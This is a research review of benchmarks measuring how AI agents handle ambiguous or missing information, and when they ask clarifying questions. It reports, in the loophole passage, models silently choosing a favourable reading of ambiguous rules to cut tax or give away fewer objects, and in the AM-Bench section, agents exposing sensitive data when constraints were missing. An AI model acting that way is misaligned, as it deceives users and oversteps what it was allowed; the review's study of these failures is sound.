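Li, Wu and Chang (2026) report in *ClarEval* that ambiguous terminology is the hardest kind of underspecification for coding agents. They had GPT-4o rewrite 750 programming problems by removing the goal, removing a technical requirement (a "premise"), or replacing a precise term with a vague one, such as "sort" with "organize". They tested eleven agents, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Qwen, and instructed them to ask questions and not to guess. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o had to write code without asking questions.

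| Measure | Missing goal | Missing premise | Ambiguous terminology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems GPT-4o solved without asking | 9.76% | 10.37% | 6.71% |
| Missing details covered by an agent's first questions | 60.5% | 60.5% | 59.8% |
| Missing details recovered by the end | 71.1% | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| Average turn on which an agent recovered a detail | 1.69 | 1.75 | 1.78 |

The last three rows are averages across the eleven agents, and they hardly differ between categories. The evidence that models handle terminology worst therefore comes mainly from the first row. Its percentages match 16, 17 and 11 solved problems out of 164, the size of the original HumanEval collection, so the gap is probably five or six problems. That experiment also measures how well GPT-4o guesses, and the agents' questions were about equally good in all three categories. With the missing information, GPT-4o solved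 89.02% of the problems, so all three kinds of change greatly lowered its score.

The most useful part of the study may be its account of how agents fail on vague terms. The researchers describe three failures:

- **Silent assumption.** The agent picks a likely meaning and writes the code. It might take "clean up" to mean deleting rows with missing values, for example. This was the most common failure when the agent had only one turn.
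- **Generic question.** The agent senses a problem but asks something like "Can you provide more details?" The simulated user responds only to specific questions, so the agent learns nothing.
- **Invented constraint.** The agent adds a condition of its own, such as assuming that the data is already sorted, and continues.

These failures call for different training. An agent that makes silent assumptions has either missed the ambiguity or decided not to ask, while one that asks generic questions is right to ask but needs practice asking specific questions. A scoring rule that rewards any question would correct the silent assumptions but encourage generic questions.

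One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a vague term. The original request is to sort a list by "id", and the vague version uses "organize" instead. CodeLlama-70B correctly interpreted "organize" as sorting and put the list in ascending order without asking. The researchers count this as a failure because the user might have wanted descending order. But the original request, as printed, doesn't specify an order either, so the vague term didn't create that ambiguity.

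### Unclear references and scope

*It Depends* (Ellinger and Groh, 2025) tested referential ambiguity in short conversations. A conversation might mention a helicopter, an owl and a drum before the user asks, "Why can it fly?" Common sense rules out the drum, but "it" could still mean the helicopter or the owl. The researchers wrote 227 such cases, translated them into four other languages, and tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 8B.

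Most responses were answers rather than requests for clarification, which made up 4.76% of GPT-4o's responses and 8.02% of Qwen3-32B's. Both models often gave a hedged answer instead, such as one that began with "if you meant". Ellinger and Groh also accepted answers that covered both the helicopter and the owl, and by this standard GPT-4o handled 81.06% of the English cases correctly. Covering both meanings is reasonable when the user wants an explanation, since two short explanations are quick to read. It works less well for actions. If a request could mean reminding either Dana or Priya, an assistant that reminds both will send one of them a message that wasn't meant for her.

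People don't always ask about unclear references either. In the building task in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), human builders almost always guessed, and the researchers found only one clarifying question that came close to addressing such an ambiguity. A builder can fix a wrong guess once the other person points it out, but an agent that guesses the same way could do more harm when it sends emails or deletes files.

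CLAMBER, ClarifyMT-Bench and ClarEval have no category for quantifier scope, as in "every reviewer must check a file". The "scope" results from ClarifyMT-Bench and from Su and Cardie concern breadth and detail, so they don't show how models handle sentences with "every" or "not".

The closest test is by Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, who used rules that combine "and" with "or". Suppose a client pays 30% tax if they live in Texas (*A*) and are married (*B*) or have donated to charity (*C*), and 10% otherwise. The rule has two readings:

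$$(A \wedge B) \vee C \qquad \text{or} \qquad A \wedge (B \vee C)$$

An unmarried client from New York who has donated to charity pays 30% under the first reading and 10% under the second. The researchers told the model to keep the tax low and repeated each case with the rates swapped. If the model always used the same reading, the client would pay 20% on average, so a model that consistently gets a lower average must be switching between readings. Among the models they tested, Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the strongest tendency to switch.

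Choi and colleagues found similar behaviour with the word "some". They told models to keep as many objects as possible, and then a user asked for some of them. Llama-3.1-70B gave away a single object in 318 of 480 trials, even though in a separate test it always predicted that the user wanted more than one. The results show that a model can find a second reading and act on it without telling the user. They don't show that models would exploit ambiguity unprompted, because these models had instructions that conflicted with the user's wishes.

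### Which rankings repeat?

The most consistent result is that models handle ambiguous words better than unclear references. All five models in CLAMBER recognised ambiguous words more accurately than unclear pronouns, and all ten in ClarifyMT-Bench asked more often about ambiguous words than about ambiguous entities. The gap in ClarifyMT-Bench ranged from 28 points for DeepSeek V3 to 1 point for Llama-3.1-70B. The two studies aren't fully independent, because ClarifyMT-Bench took some of its requests from CLAMBER. The ambiguous words may also be unusually easy examples, since words like "seal" have well-known double meanings.

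Models also seem to overlook ambiguity about breadth and detail. The models in Su and Cardie's study rarely named this type, and those in Luo and colleagues' study asked about it least. The two studies used different requests and measured different abilities, so their agreement is more convincing. It is still unclear how often users would want a clarifying question in these cases.

The evidence that vague terms are especially hard is weaker because it rests mainly on a difference of five or six programming problems in ClarEval.

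The prompt can also affect performance more than the category of ambiguity does. When Tao and colleagues reminded search agents that requests might be ambiguous, the average F1 for detecting ambiguity rose from 45.3% to 64.9%, and Qwen3.6-Max's rose from 16.0% to 51.8%. A prompt that doesn't mention ambiguity can make models ask less often. When Ellinger and Groh told GPT-4o to respond in simple language, its rate of asking about unclear references fell from 4.76% to 0.09%.

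## Which missing information do agents handle worst?

In AM-Bench, the benchmark that most directly compares missing goals, context and constraints, agents do worst when constraints are missing. They usually finish the task but break a rule that the request left out, and they rarely ask first. Other benchmarks rank the categories differently, though some of those rankings are based on only a handful of tasks.

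### Goals, context and constraints

For each of AM-Bench's 48 tasks, Huang and colleagues wrote a complete request and six weaker versions, each with the goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or missing. They tested five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) in four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw), the software frameworks that connect a model to its tools. Each of the 20 model-harness pairs attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

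A run is complete if the agent took the required steps and produced the required output. It is compliant if the agent broke none of the rules in the complete request, and successful if it is both complete and compliant.

| Version of the request | Complete | Compliant | Successful | Agent asked a question | Estimated success if users had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete request | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
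| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Agents failed differently in the three categories. Huang and colleagues examined one pair, GLM-5.3 with Codex, in more detail. When the goal was missing, it did not take the final action, such as submitting a result, in 71.7% of runs. When the context was ambiguous, it consulted misleading sources in 75.3% of runs. When the constraints were missing, it exposed sensitive data in 95.0% of runs, compared with 0.7% when the request was complete.

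Agents used the most tokens (the units of text a model processes) when context was ambiguous or missing. They averaged about 181,000 with ambiguous context and 166,000 with missing context, compared with 107,000 for the complete request. They probably used the extra tokens to find and compare sources. More of these runs also hit the five-minute time limit, but the ranking of the three missing categories stays the same when all timed-out runs are excluded.

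The most consistent result is that agents rarely ask about missing constraints. All 20 pairs asked more often when the goal was missing than when the constraints were. Nineteen also asked more often about missing context than about missing constraints, and the other pair never asked about either. This pattern held even though the harness strongly affected how often a model asked. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of underspecified runs with NullClaw and in 3.0% with OpenClaw.

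### Are the AM-Bench scores fair?

Nobody answered the agents' questions. If an agent asked what the goal was and waited for a reply, the run counted as a failure, even though asking was the right thing to do. Huang and colleagues therefore estimated what would have happened if the user had replied:

$$J' = (1 - C)\,J + C\,F$$

Here *J* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and *C* is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't. *F* is how often the same model and harness succeeded on the complete version of the same task. A run scores *F* if the agent asked a question and *J* if it didn't.

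When the goal was missing, agents asked in 31.8% of runs, and 95.2% of the runs in which they asked failed. The same systems succeeded 80.3% of the time on the complete versions of those tasks, so the gain is about 0.318 × 0.952 × 0.803 = 0.243, or 24 percentage points. Adjusting for runs in which agents asked and succeeded anyway hardly lowers this. When the constraints were missing, agents asked in only 4.9% of runs, and all of those failed. Their success rate on the complete versions was 64.8%, so the gain is 0.049 × 0.648 = 0.032, or 3 percentage points.

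If users had answered, the estimated success rate would be higher for missing goals than for missing context, the reverse of the measured order. Missing constraints would still have the lowest rate, mainly because agents so rarely asked about them. If agents had asked about constraints as often as about goals, and the answers had helped as much, the gain would have been 0.318 × 0.648 = 0.206, or about 21 points.

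The estimate is generous to agents that ask. It assumes that one question recovers everything in the complete request, including details the agent didn't ask about. It also ignores anything the agent did before asking, so an agent that opened a forbidden file and then asked for permission gets the same credit as one that asked first.

A bigger problem is that Huang and colleagues scored agents on rules the agents had no way of knowing. The meeting-scheduling task with missing constraints has less informative tool descriptions, as well as a misleading instruction. In the complete version, one description warns that the tool opens private account information and isn't needed, but with constraints missing, it says only that the tool opens the readiness profile for the task.

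The instructions for writing these versions allow similar misleading guidance in other tasks, so the success rate of zero is weak evidence of how careful the agents were.

The version with ambiguous constraints is a fairer test, because the scheduling request still bans clearly secret material. Agents succeeded in 33.7% of these runs, more than with ambiguous goals or context, so by success rate they handled constraints best. But they broke a rule in more than half the runs and asked a question in only 5.8%.

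### The worst category changes with the benchmark

LHAW covers three benchmarks: TheAgentCompany (office tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software) and MCP-Atlas (tasks that require calls to a wide range of tools). Pu and colleagues report pass@3, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three attempts. The table below averages their results across five models on TheAgentCompany and MCP-Atlas, and across four on SWE-Bench Pro. The figures in brackets show the change in points when agents could question a simulated user.

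| Missing information | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 42.7% (+27.3) | 31.0% (+7.9) | 60.7% (+10.7) |
| Constraint | 33.5% (+38.4) | 42.7% (+5.6) | 75.0% (+1.5) |
| Input | 39.6% (+36.3) | 30.0% (+1.4) | 83.7% (+7.6) |
| Context | 83.3% (+3.3) | no cases | 81.3% (+10.4) |

On MCP-Atlas, four of the five models handled missing constraints worst. The results for the fifth model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, were within 0.1 points of each other for missing goals, constraints and inputs. All four models on SWE-Bench Pro handled missing goals worst. On TheAgentCompany, four of five models handled missing inputs worst, but for GPT-5.2 the gap between inputs and goals was only 0.3 points.

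The type of work may explain some of these differences. An agent repairing software can often find a missing file by searching the code, but the code may not show what new behaviour the user wants. This would explain why agents did much better with missing inputs than with missing goals on SWE-Bench Pro. It doesn't explain the results on TheAgentCompany, where agents could also search for files but did about equally badly with both.

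Many of the score differences between categories are too small to support a ranking. The MCP-Atlas percentages match counts out of 52 requests with a missing goal, 49 with a missing constraint, 49 with a missing input and 12 with missing context. The average difference between constraints and inputs is therefore about three requests. The context scores on SWE-Bench Pro also fit a sample of 12, so one request changes a model's score by about eight points. The high context scores are therefore not good evidence that agents handle missing context well.

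The categories also overlap. A request missing both its goal and a constraint counts in both rows, even if only one of the gaps caused the failure. How Pu and colleagues chose the requests could also affect the ranking. For MCP-Atlas, they selected 50 requests on which every trial had failed, 30 with mixed results and 20 that agents had solved reliably. A category that happened to include more of the requests that always failed would have a low score for that reason alone.

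LHAW's results for constraints neither confirm nor contradict those from AM-Bench, because LHAW's constraints are mostly limits and date ranges rather than permissions. Asking also had a very different effect in LHAW. On MCP-Atlas, it raised the average for missing constraints from 33.5% to 71.8%, slightly above the average for missing goals. A user can easily supply a date range once the agent asks for it.

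### Is vague wording worse than a missing detail?

Pu and colleagues also compared three ways of removing the same details from the office tasks, using Gemini 3 Flash as the agent. Its pass@3 was 29.6% when they deleted the detail, 27.5% when they replaced it with a generic phrase, and 19.2% when they replaced it with a vague one. Some changes turned the request into a different but complete task. These cases don't explain the difference, because the figures without them are 32.1%, 29.8% and 20.3%.

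In AM-Bench, agents did worse when information was missing than when it was worded ambiguously. Pass@3 was 23.8% for missing goals and 39.7% for ambiguous ones, 34.3% and 42.9% for context, and 0% and 43.3% for constraints.

Different definitions could explain much of this disagreement. In LHAW, the vague and deleted versions of a task lack the same detail. Both versions of the spreadsheet task omit the exact colour, although the vague one still mentions a shade of blue. In AM-Bench, the missing version often lacks more than the ambiguous one. The sales-report request with ambiguous context still names the tool for submitting the report and the files to create, but the version with missing context also omits these.

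The results also depend on how questions are scored. In AM-Bench, agents asked more than twice as often about missing goals as about ambiguous ones, and most of the runs in which they asked counted as failures. If users had answered, the estimated success rate would have been 36.6% for missing goals and 31.6% for ambiguous ones. This agrees with LHAW and fits Pu and colleagues' explanation that an agent notices a deleted detail more easily than a vague one. For context and constraints, the estimated success rate is still higher when the information is ambiguous than when it is missing.

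AgentAbstain offers a third comparison. It pairs tasks that agents should carry out with tasks they should leave alone. Liu and colleagues found that agents got both tasks right in an average of 51% of pairs when the task to leave alone lacked a parameter, and 39% when it had an ambiguous action. All of the 17 models except GLM-5 did better on missing parameters.

This difference doesn't seem to come from the tasks that agents should have carried out. In pairs where the agent completed that task, it held back on the other task 63% of the time for missing parameters and 48% for ambiguous actions. Agents may notice an empty field more easily than a verb with two meanings. If a user asks an agent to "clear" a folder, for example, it could archive the files or delete them, and either tool would run without an error. The sample is small, with 30 to 39 pairs in each category.

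LHAW and AgentAbstain both suggest that vague wording is harder for agents than a plain omission. AM-Bench is weaker evidence on this point, because its two versions often differ in how much information they remove.

### Missing details in programming

*ClarifyCodeBench* has a more detailed list of gaps than the other benchmarks. Two annotators deleted information from 419 programming problems, leaving one gap in 199 problems, two in 169 and three in 51. They sorted the 690 gaps into ten types and wrote a question for each gap.

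| Type | Example of a question the model should ask |
|---|---|
| Terminology | What do the symbols in the grid mean? |
| Behaviour | Should the program change the original object or return a new one? |
| Edge cases | What should it return if there is no solution? |
| Indices and ranges | Does the numbering start at 0 or 1? |
| Ordering and atomicity | Do the updates happen one by one or all at once? |
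| Output format | Should each answer be on its own line? |
| Comparison rules | Which item comes first if two have the same score? |
| Units | Is the time in seconds or minutes? |
| Collection semantics | What makes an item in the list active? |
| Numerical precision | How many decimal places do you need? |

Models were instructed to ask one question at a time if the problem was ambiguous and otherwise to write the code. A hit means the model asked the question the annotators had written. On numerical precision, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o had a hit rate of 100%, while Qwen3-235B had a hit rate of 0%. None of the five models with this breakdown in the results exceeded 16.7% on collection semantics or 12.5% on comparison rules, and three had a hit rate of 0% on ordering.

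These rates probably come from very few gaps. A rate of 12.5% fits one hit out of eight, and 16.7% fits one out of six. Three models had the same hit rate on units, 66.7%, and three had the same rate on numerical precision, which is much more likely with two or three gaps than with fifty. The actual counts could be larger multiples of these, but most of the 690 gaps may well be in other types, since terminology and output format are the most common. The ranking from precision down to comparison rules is therefore weak evidence.

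Some of the gaps may not need a question. In one example, a program starts with a stack of 100 cards, each with a 0 on it, and performs up to 100 operations that each add or remove one card. The annotators deleted a sentence saying that the stack is never empty when a card has to be removed. The remaining text already implies this, because 100 cards are enough for 100 removals. The model's code failed because it started with an empty stack, which contradicts the remaining text.

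In another example, the task is to find the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string. The annotators deleted a sample showing that the answer for "ABC" is "ABCBA". The model's program would return "ABCCBA", a palindrome but not the shortest one. The problem statement still specified the shortest palindrome, so the model needed to read it more carefully, and a question would only have confirmed what the user had already written. If many of the gaps are like these, the benchmark underestimates how well models judge when to ask.

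The clearest result is that models rarely find every gap. The best model asked the right question 30% of the time in problems with one gap, but no model asked both questions more than 8% of the time in problems with two. These figures rely on the same labels but cover far more problems than the scores for the rare types.

### Missing choices in data science

In Ambig-DS, an agent builds a program that makes predictions from a table. One original task is to predict the number of bicycle rentals, stored in a column named "count". Stoisser and colleagues renamed this column "val_1", added an invented column named "val_2" with the same distribution of values, and asked the agent to predict "value". Nothing in the request or the data shows which column the user wants.

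The five agents chose the wrong column in 39% to 63% of such tasks, about the rate expected from guessing, and almost never told the user that they had made a choice. The agents could clearly use an answer when they got one. When they could ask one question, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the right column in 88% of tasks, up from 26%, and GPT-5.4 did so in 71%, up from 27%.

The second group of tasks leaves out the measure of success. An agent may need to know whether the user will score its estimated probabilities or only its yes-or-no predictions. Agents optimized for a different measure in 5% to 18% of these tasks. In another 8% to 49%, they made no real attempt, for example by predicting the same value for every case.

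How often agents asked depended heavily on the instructions. With a prompt that discouraged unnecessary questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked in 94% of tasks with two possible columns and in none of the complete ones. With the same kind of prompt, GPT-5.4 never asked about a missing measure, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 5% of the time. A prompt that encouraged questions made agents ask more often both when information was missing and when the task was complete. On complete tasks with a clear target column, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's questions were about style.

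This comparison doesn't show that agents notice two competing columns more easily than a missing measure, because the two groups of tasks differ in other ways too. For example, an agent can often make a reasonable guess about the measure, but it has no reason to choose "val_1" over "val_2".

### When the gap is visible

In *UserBench*, the traveller's request gives no sign of an unstated preference. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead tests what models do when they can see that a preference is missing. Suppose a user ranks apartment A above B and C but hasn't compared B with C. The agent can choose A without asking if it is available, but if A is taken, it has to ask which of B and C the user prefers.

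The rule is that an agent should act if at least one choice is acceptable however the user fills the gap:

$$\bigcap_{p \in P} \Gamma(p) \neq \varnothing$$

*P* is the set of complete rankings that fit what the user has said, and Γ(*p*) is the set of acceptable choices under ranking *p*. The intersection, written ∩, contains only the choices that appear in all these sets. When A is available, both possible rankings lead to A, so the intersection contains A. When A is taken, one ranking leads to B and the other to C, so the intersection is empty.

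The benchmark has 4,320 problems about apartments, meetings, matching people and dividing up objects. The problems come in pairs, and the model should act in one and ask a question or make a suggestion in the other. Some pairs have a missing preference, and others don't specify how to combine several people's preferences. In the rest, the constraints may be impossible to satisfy, in which case the model should propose the cheapest permitted change.

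GPT-6 Astra made the right kind of decision in 92.6% of problems. Of its 321 errors, 303 were in problems where it should simply have acted. Its error rate was 14.0% in those problems and 0.8% in problems where it should have asked or proposed a change. Most of Claude 5 Sonnet's errors (468 of 551) were also in problems where it should have acted. Preferences were the easiest of the three kinds for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not for Claude 5 Sonnet.

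These models therefore rarely overlooked a gap that mattered when they could see it, and more often intervened over one that didn't. This was easier in these problems than in ordinary work, because the model had to choose between acting, asking and changing the constraints. The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. In a separate set of 540 pairs, GPT-6 Astra made both decisions correctly in 76.7% of pairs with the original instructions and in 98.3% when the instructions spelled out what each response should contain.

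Agents are less reliable when they have to discover during a long task that information is missing. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in five harnesses on tasks that use simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Slack. In one example, a woman asks an agent to reply to her husband's email and arrange a new time for dinner. Her preferred time isn't in any email, calendar or message, so the agent has to ask her.

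In tasks that required information from the user, agents failed to consult the user in 29.5% of attempts. The best combination of model and harness across the whole benchmark, GPT-6 Astra with OpenHands, succeeded in 70.0% of attempts. The effect of the harness varied by model. In tasks that required clarification, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 10.3 points higher with OpenHands than with a simple harness, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 10.7 points lower.

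The 29.5% shows that the newest agents still sometimes carry on without information that only the user has. It doesn't estimate how often agents overlook gaps in everyday use, because annotators designed these tasks so that the need to consult the user would cause the failure, and kept a task only if one of several strong models had failed it without help. The figure also combines missing times, names, choices and other details, so it doesn't identify the hardest category.

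### Are gaps that leave no trace the hardest?

A plausible explanation for these results is that agents overlook missing information when nothing in the request shows that it is missing. A request that names a file but not what to do with it is obviously incomplete, whereas one that fails to mention that a folder is private looks finished. This explanation fits the AM-Bench results, in which agents asked about missing goals more than six times as often as about missing constraints. It also fits the results from *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, in which models nearly always responded when a visible gap prevented them from making a choice.

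Other results don't fit the idea that the main problem is the lack of a trace. In AM-Bench, an ambiguous constraint leaves a trace because the request still contains a prohibition, though its limits are unclear. Yet agents asked about ambiguous constraints only slightly more often than about missing ones (5.8% versus 4.9%). A vague phrase also leaves more of a trace than a deletion, but LHAW's agent did worse with vague phrases. Similarly, AgentAbstain's agents did worse with ambiguous actions than with missing parameters.

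An agent may proceed even after seeing clear evidence of a problem. Some AgentAbstain tasks contain a problem that appears only after the agent calls a tool. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, a tool had returned the evidence of the problem before the agent went ahead.

Another explanation is that agents ask when they can't continue. An agent without a goal has nothing to produce, and a required field without a value can block a tool call. A missing or unclear prohibition doesn't block anything. An ambiguous goal such as "a suitable summary" still lets the agent write some kind of summary, which would explain why AM-Bench agents asked less often about ambiguous goals than about missing ones.

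This explanation fits AM-Bench and AgentAbstain better, but it has exceptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro could have picked one of the two columns in Ambig-DS, yet it asked in 94% of those tasks. A program can also print a number when the user hasn't specified the decimal places, but three models asked about that every time, in what was probably a tiny sample. Instructions may matter more than either explanation, since ClarEval's agents, which were told to ask rather than guess, covered missing goals, missing requirements and vague terms about equally well.

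None of these studies varied whether the request hints at the missing information separately from whether the agent can continue without it. A direct test could use a payroll request with no overtime rate. The payroll tool would reject the calculation in one version and silently use a default rate in another. Each version could be run with and without a mention that the company has a special overtime rate. Comparing how often agents asked for the rate would show whether the tool's rejection or the mention of a special rate matters more.

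## Do models learn separate kinds of ambiguity or one skill of asking?

Suppose a developer trains a model on requests with missing dates, file names and recipients, and a user then asks it to "remind her about the deadline" when "her" could be Dana or Priya. If the model has learned a separate cue for each category, such as that an email needs a recipient, its training won't help with the pronoun. But if it has learned to detect when its next action depends on something only the user knows, it should handle the pronoun almost as well as a model trained on ambiguous pronouns.

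Researchers can tell these hypotheses apart with a held-out category, one that appears in the test but not in training. The share of the possible improvement that carries over is

$$T = \frac{s_{\text{other}} - s_0}{s_{\text{own}} - s_0}$$

Here *s*₀ is the untrained model's score on the held-out category, *s*ₒₜₕₑᵣ is its score after training on other categories, and *s*ₒwₙ is its score after training on the held-out category itself. *T* should be near 0 if models learn separate cues and near 1 if they learn a single skill.

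Training could also make a model more willing to ask without improving its judgement. Such a model would ask more often in the held-out category, but also when the request is complete, and its questions would be no more useful. A good test therefore also measures how often the model asks unnecessary questions and how useful its questions are.

### New domains with the same categories

Many results that papers call transfer involve a new domain but the same categories of ambiguity. Trinh and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-32B on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested both on 30 new tasks from each domain. During training, the model earned 0.3 points for each question that matched a hidden gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and received a further reward at the end for the share of gaps it found. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the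 share of questions that were relevant with the share of gaps the model resolved.

| Test tasks | Untrained | Trained on the other domain | Trained on the same domain | *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 18% | 30% | 46% | 0.43 |
| Software | 4% | 12% | 21% | 0.47 |

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, rather than domain-specific rules. However, less than half of the improvement carried over to the other domain, which suggests that much of what the model learned depends on the domain. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether models learn each type of ambiguity separately, because both domains contain missing information, ambiguous requests and contradictions. Since the tasks are already labeled by type, someone could train a model on two of the types and test it on the third.

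### From missing details to false premises

Very few experiments leave a whole category out of training. The closest is AskBench, for which Zhao and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on requests with missing details and another on requests with false premises. They tested both copies on both kinds of request and on mathematics problems with a missing value, adapted from QuestBench. Coverage is the share of conversations in which the model dealt with every checklist item before answering.

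| Test | Measure | Untrained | Trained on missing details | Trained on false premises | *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing details | Coverage | 21.4% | 67.9% | 80.7% | 1.28 |
| Missing details | Correct answers | 33.2% | 61.5% | 61.7% | 1.01 |
| False premises | Coverage | 18.8% | 64.1% | 89.4% | 0.64 |
| False premises | Correct answers | 44.3% | 62.8% | 54.8% | 1.76 |
| Missing values (maths) | Coverage | 37.9% | 83.5% | 68.2% | 0.66 |
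| Missing values (maths) | Correct answers | 32.0% | 53.9% | 38.8% | 0.31 |

On AskBench itself, training on the other category improved accuracy at least as much as training on the same one. But accuracy also depends on how well the models answer questions in general, which also improved a great deal. On complete medical questions, the untrained model scored 65.3%, the model trained on missing details 93.6%, and the model trained on false premises 99.2%, compared with 94.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that answers complete questions better will probably do better on weakened ones too, even if its clarifying questions haven't improved.

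Coverage is a more relevant measure, and its results are more mixed. Training on false premises transferred fully to missing details, while training on missing details gave about two-thirds of the possible improvement on false premises. The hardest case is false premises in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that neither model trained on. Coverage there rose from 5.9% to 42.5% after training on missing details and to 78.3% after training on false premises, so *T* is 0.51 when both the category and the source of the questions are new.

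Some of the transfer may be a habit of not answering straight away. Zhao and colleagues also ran a strict version that required a clarification in the first message and a final answer in the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered immediately in 387 of 400 conversations with false premises and scored 1.0%, although it had corrected all the false claims in 73.5% of them. Each trained model got 70–75% of the possible improvement in accuracy on the category it hadn't practised. Since the strict version mainly penalises early answers, these gains show that the habit of waiting transfers, but not that the model knows what to ask.

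The two categories also overlap. Both training sets came from the same mathematics and medical collections, and in both, the model earned rewards for raising checklist items with the user before answering. In one example, a user believes the diabetes drug metformin works by stimulating insulin secretion. The model corrects this and asks whether the user meant metformin, which is much like asking for a missing detail. Transfer between less similar kinds of ambiguity, such as from missing dates to scope ambiguity, could be much weaker.

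Some evidence suggests that the models became too willing to ask. The model trained on false premises asked at least one question after it had everything it needed in 14.1% of conversations with missing details, compared with 3.0% for the model trained on missing details. On IN3, a separate set of clear and vague tasks, the share of clear tasks that the models answered directly fell from 100% to 62.5% and 50%. Each drop is probably only three or four tasks, because all the published percentages fit a sample of 8 clear tasks and 17 vague ones.

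"Missing details" is a broad category. Zhao and colleagues checked a sample of 50 such requests and found that 25% of the missing items were units or quantities, 23% constraints, 18% time periods, 16% medical or other specialist context, and 11% the people or things involved. Building tasks that each leave out only one of these kinds of detail would test the two hypotheses much more directly than AskBench does.

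### Does a keyword reward teach a template?

A reward that specifies what a good question looks like in each category can push a model towards separate cues. *Clarify or Answer* (Cao, Wen and Wang, 2026) used such a reward for questions about photographs. One of its examples asks whether a photograph was taken in the first or second half of the year. Even if the season is visible, the answer depends on the hemisphere, because the seasons are reversed in the south.

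The dataset has 266 ambiguous questions in five categories: location and orientation, time, cultural background, attributes, and relationships. One model, the controller, decides whether to ask, and a second model writes the clarifying question. The second model is trained by reinforcement learning, and its reward is the sum of five parts.

| What the reward checks | Points |
|---|---|
| The output ends in a question mark and has fewer than 50 words | −0.5 or 0.5 |
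| It has a typical question pattern and a keyword for the category | −0.1, 0.1 or 0.3 |
| The reply changes the final answer | −0.3 or 0.5 |
| The wording differs from the user's question | −0.3, −0.1 or 0.3 |
| It resembles a question that a person approved | 0 to 1 |

Suppose the patterns include "which" and the keywords for location include "country". "Which country is this?" scores the full 0.3 on the second part. "Is this north or south of the equator?" may score only 0.1 or −0.1, even though it asks for exactly the information the model needs. A model that starts every location question with "which country" would score well on this part without looking closely at the photograph.

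The keywords have limited influence on the total, though, because the second part accounts for only 0.4 of the 3.8 points between the best and worst possible scores. Resemblance to the approved question counts for more, and it too can favour stock wording if the approved questions are alike. The third part should discourage templates, since a question has to affect the answer to earn its 0.5 points. But it checks only whether the answer changed, so a useful question loses 0.3 points if it confirms a correct first guess.

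A template is harmless if the missing detail belongs to one of the five categories. It would fail on a question such as "Which of these knives should I use?", where the model needs to know what the user is cutting. Cao and colleagues, however, tested their system on two datasets with other kinds of ambiguity. One of them, ClearVQA, has ambiguity in the question or the image rather than in missing background. They report that the system beat both prompting and supervised fine-tuning on all the datasets.

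This is evidence against a rigid template, but it doesn't measure how much the five categories helped with the new ones. The new datasets also differ in their images and questions, and final accuracy depends partly on the controller. It would be worth testing the controller and the question writer separately on a held-out category, because a model might recognise an unfamiliar gap but ask about it badly.

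### Naming the type before asking

A model can also use categories without any training. In *Clarifying Ambiguities*, the researchers describe AT-CoT, a prompt that tells a model to name the type of ambiguity in a search query before it writes a clarifying question. The taxonomy has three types, and each suggests what to do next:

- **Semantic:** the query has several meanings, and the model should find out which one applies.
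- **Specify:** the query covers too much, and the model should ask for more detail.
- **Generalize:** the query is narrower than what the user wants, and the model should suggest a broader topic.

The third type doesn't fit easily under ambiguity or missing information. In the paper's example, someone searches for "mirror effect in small room". The person may want to know where to place a mirror, which would call for "specify". But they may really want advice on decorating a small room, in which case more detail about mirrors would move the search further from what they need.

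The researchers compared four prompts, which separate the effect of knowing the types from the effect of reasoning before asking.

| | Without definitions of the types | With definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | Standard | AT-standard |
| Reasoning, then a question | Chain of thought | AT-CoT |

If AT-CoT beat only the standard prompt, reasoning alone could explain the gain. Beating ordinary chain of thought suggests that the types also help, and beating AT-standard suggests that the model has to apply the types, not just read them. The researchers tested the prompts on collections of human-written clarifying questions and on document searches with simulated users, and report that the experiments support AT-CoT.

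The first of these tests scores a question by how closely it resembles a person's question. A good question about mirror placement would score badly if the person had asked about interior design, so the search results are the more useful test. In both tests, the prompt supplies the categories, so a success shows that categories can help a model choose a question, but not that training gives it separate skills.

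### Are there separate directions inside the model?

Another way to approach the problem is to look at a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Nikas and colleagues used their sentence pairs from AmbiEnt to find a direction in the activations for each of four categories: pragmatic, lexical, scope and syntactic ambiguity. For category *c*, the direction is the average difference between the two sentences in each pair:

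$$v_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i=1}^{N_c}\bigl(h(a_i) - h(b_i)\bigr)$$

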